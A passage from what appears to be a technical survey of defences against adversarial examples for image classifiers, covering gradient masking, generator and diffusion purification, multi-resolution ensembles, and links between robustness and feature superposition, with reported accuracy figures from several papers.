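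Defences can disrupt the gradients an attacker relies on. Rounding removes them. Random transformations change the gradient on every run, so a single one is a poor guide. Defences that run a long optimisation before classifying can make gradients vanish or explode. In each case, the attacker can use other methods to find a useful direction in which to change the input.

Thermometer codes even undid some of the benefit of adversarial training. The designers reported 80% accuracy at 8/255 when they combined the two. The adapted attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack. In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80%. This was a warning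 sign, because an attacker with full access can also use the other network's examples, so a direct attack that does worse must be failing to search properly.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same failure:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget barely raises the attack's success.
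- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some images, although it could replace the image altogether.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, so passing such checks doesn't rule out masking. The main lesson is that someone has to attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works, not just rerun the attacks that defeated earlier defences. Athalye and colleagues also point out that increasing the attacker's computing time, say from one second to ten per adversarial example, doesn't make a defence more robust.

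### Moving each input to the nearest plausible image

Input cleaning tries to undo the perturbation before classification. Fawzi and colleagues replace each input with the closest image that the generator can produce. This guarantees that the classifier withstands any change smaller than half the distance to the nearest generated image of another class.

The step leaves accuracy on generated images unchanged and needs no adversarial training. How much robustness it adds depends on the classifier. On generated house numbers, a small LeNet's boundary was 3.3% of an image's length away when the changed image had to come from the generator, but 0.39% away when any change was allowed. The step would guarantee half the first distance, which is about four times the second. For ResNet-101, the two distances were 3.1% and 1.4%, so the guaranteed distance would be only about a tenth larger than the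 second.

Cleaning can't move the classifier's boundary between generated images, and that boundary is necessarily close when the generator is smooth and has many latent dimensions. Defense-GAN, which looks for the closest image from a trained generator, has this limit. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator itself could produce. An exact search would return such a digit unchanged and the classifier would get it wrong, so they put the exact method's theoretical accuracy under attack at 0%. Defense-GAN keeps the 55% accuracy shown in the table because its search is inexact and moves even images it should leave alone, which disrupts the attack.

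Finding the nearest point exactly is also impractical for a complicated generator. The cleaning step replaces a real photograph with an image the generator can make, so any detail lost in that step is missing from the classifier's input.

### Purification by diffusion

Diffusion models are better generators, and they offer a different way to clean an image. DiffPure adds random noise to the input, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The classifier gets the denoised image, and neither network has to train on attacks.

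The added noise has little effect on a score by itself, because random changes mostly cancel out while the attacker's changes add up. The noise is about three times the size of the attacker's change of 0.031 per value, and is meant to mask it so that the denoiser removes both.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how cleaning methods respond to small changes and found that they mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation, and rarely return an attacked image to its original state. Diffusion also changes clean images substantially, unlike blurring or JPEG compression. A common way of approximating masked gradients assumes that cleaning hardly changes the image, so it works well against JPEG and poorly against diffusion. A diffusion defence can therefore look strong because it was tested with an unsuitable method.

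*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. It also cites a later evaluation that found the gains from diffusion were overestimated. In the tests of *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), DiffPure reached 54.10% with 100 denoising steps and 50.78% with ten. The test settings differ, so a stronger attack may not explain the whole drop.

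Those lower figures may still be too high. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the adapted attacks previously used on DiffPure were too weak, and builds a stronger one. It also reports that a reliable test takes a lot of computation. Each attack step must go through a chain of denoising steps, and the noise differs on every run.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how difficult it can be to test a defence. One attack on a diffusion defence used a second network to approximate the denoiser. Accuracy under this attack was 69%, slightly higher than with no attack, and the perturbations worked no better than random noise. Without that comparison, one might have mistaken the 69% for robustness. A later attack succeeded, but it took two days on two data-centre GPUs.

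The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) warned that standard gradient attacks might be unsuitable for purification defences and recommended a different procedure. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under a version of PGD that averages over the defence's randomness. Because a defence's results depend on the attack, the fair figure for each defence is its lowest. The same paper found that an earlier method's robust accuracy fell by 22.78% when the attack also accounted for the guidance that steered the method's denoising.

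If about half of the images are still classified correctly under attack, purification is a substantial gain over an ordinary network's 0% and comparable to the early results of adversarial training. But that is much lower than the first reported scores, and each answer requires many runs of a large network.

### Many resolutions and many votes

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses ideas from human vision. Our eyes make tiny involuntary movements, so we recognise an object from a stream of slightly different views. The paper's classifier receives several versions of each picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with added noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.

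They also noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's output from "dog" to "car", earlier layers often remain closer to "dog". So they trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the outputs with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose four layers score "dog" 2 points above "car", and an attacker makes a fifth score "car" 20 points above "dog". Averaging the scores gives "car" a lead of (20 − 8)/5 = 2.4. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores, and takes a middle value for each class. Here that gives 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the one extreme score doesn't decide the result.

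Without adversarial training, the design reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With some adversarial training, it reached 78% and 51%, better than any earlier model. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, as researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the publicly available version of the defense and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. It scored somewhat lower on CIFAR-10 than the larger models in the original paper.

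| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Two adapted attacks, better result for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD with many steps did better than AutoAttack, which suggests that the randomness was obscuring the gradient. CrossMax also obscured it. Zhang and colleagues found adversarial examples for a version that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and when they tried these on the real defence, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.6%. They also tested the original evaluation on a modified classifier that was guaranteed to have an adversarial example near every input, and the evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

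The first version of this re-evaluation reported almost no robustness, but its attack had a serious bug. The attack ran in rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's result rather than from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbations could therefore grow by up to 8 brightness levels per round, reaching as much as 160 out of 255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

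Fort also attacked a stronger model, which combines all 54 layers of its network, within the proper budget, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the model, because they also change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the model that an attacked image of a house showed a road and that one of the sea showed a mountain. This fits the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, but we can't estimate how often it happens from two chosen pictures and a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues saw recognisable changes in only some of their adversarial examples.

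The design therefore seems to provide a real but small gain without adversarial training, about 11% to 14% for the public version, and a better attack could lower that further. This result also weakens the idea that a network must be robust if attacks on it produce meaningful pictures.

Most ensembles of separate networks also remain vulnerable to adapted attacks, as Philippon and Gagné (2023) note in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. Error-correcting codes give each class a string of binary digits, and separate classifiers predict the digits. With the codes 00000, 11100 and 00111, any two classes differ in at least three places, so the nearest code is still the right one if a single digit is wrong. An attacker has to change at least two digits, but perturbations often transfer between networks, so one change to the image may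 change both. Philippon and Gagné found these ensembles more robust than ordinary ones, and improved them further with adversarial training.

### Depth, width and other design choices

Researchers also change the depth and width of convolutional networks, their activation functions, and the stem (the first layers, which process the raw pixels). They usually combine these changes with adversarial training, so the results show how much design adds to it. Peng and colleagues proposed design principles for robust convolutional networks in 2023, and Salvatore and colleagues examined a network from that work. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 71.07%, a few points below that of the best networks from Bartoldson and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues.

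These networks differ in size and training data as well as design, so the comparison can't isolate the effects of depth, activations or the stem. But after adversarial training, very different designs have robust accuracies within four points of one another, while an ordinary Wide ResNet without that training has a robust accuracy of zero.

### Would less superposition help?

If overlapping features make networks fragile, a design that separates those features should be more robust. So far, researchers have mostly studied the reverse, by training networks on attacks and measuring how their features change.

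Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a sparse autoencoder to measure each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activation. They then computed the number of effective features as

F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

Four equal shares give F = 4, and shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ give 2.83. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so 2.83 effective features in two neurons give a value of 1.41.

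Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. If superposition caused the fragility in a simple way, the number should always have fallen. It as much as doubled on easy two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with as many as four times their original number.

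Networks can therefore become more robust while superposition rises, at least by this measure. The measure depends heavily on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, and Bereska and colleagues don't claim to have established cause and effect. Still, the result conflicts with the simplest reading of Gorton and Lewis, who saw signs of less superposition in robust versions of ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training often made their toy models more robust than the level of superposition predicted. They suspect that how features overlap matters as well as how much.

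Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the faint, non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, leaving fewer features to store. A wide network might also drop them but fill the freed space with more robust features, which would raise the total. Counting features can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't show which features the network dropped.

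Nobody seems to have run the direct test on a large network for either superposition or the dimension of perceptual manifolds. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's features more nearly at right angles to each other makes changes to a single feature more reliable, but leaves open whether doing so would also reduce adversarial vulnerability.

A smaller experiment restricts how many input values each feature can use. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) describes an image by weighted sums over all its pixels, chosen to capture as much variation as possible. A sparse version allows only a few pixels in each sum. If a weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over 3,072 values, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the sum by up to √3,072 · ε, or about 55ε. If the weights cover only 30 values, the largest shift is about 5.5ε.

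*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives exact robustness certificates for linear classifiers on sparse PCA features. In experiments with a small nonlinear network, sparse PCA withstood attacks better than ordinary PCA, whether or not the attacker had access to the model, and accuracy on clean inputs was similar. The gain didn't depend on adversarial training. However, the paper doesn't compare sparse PCA with the best robust networks, and it leaves larger architectures to future work.
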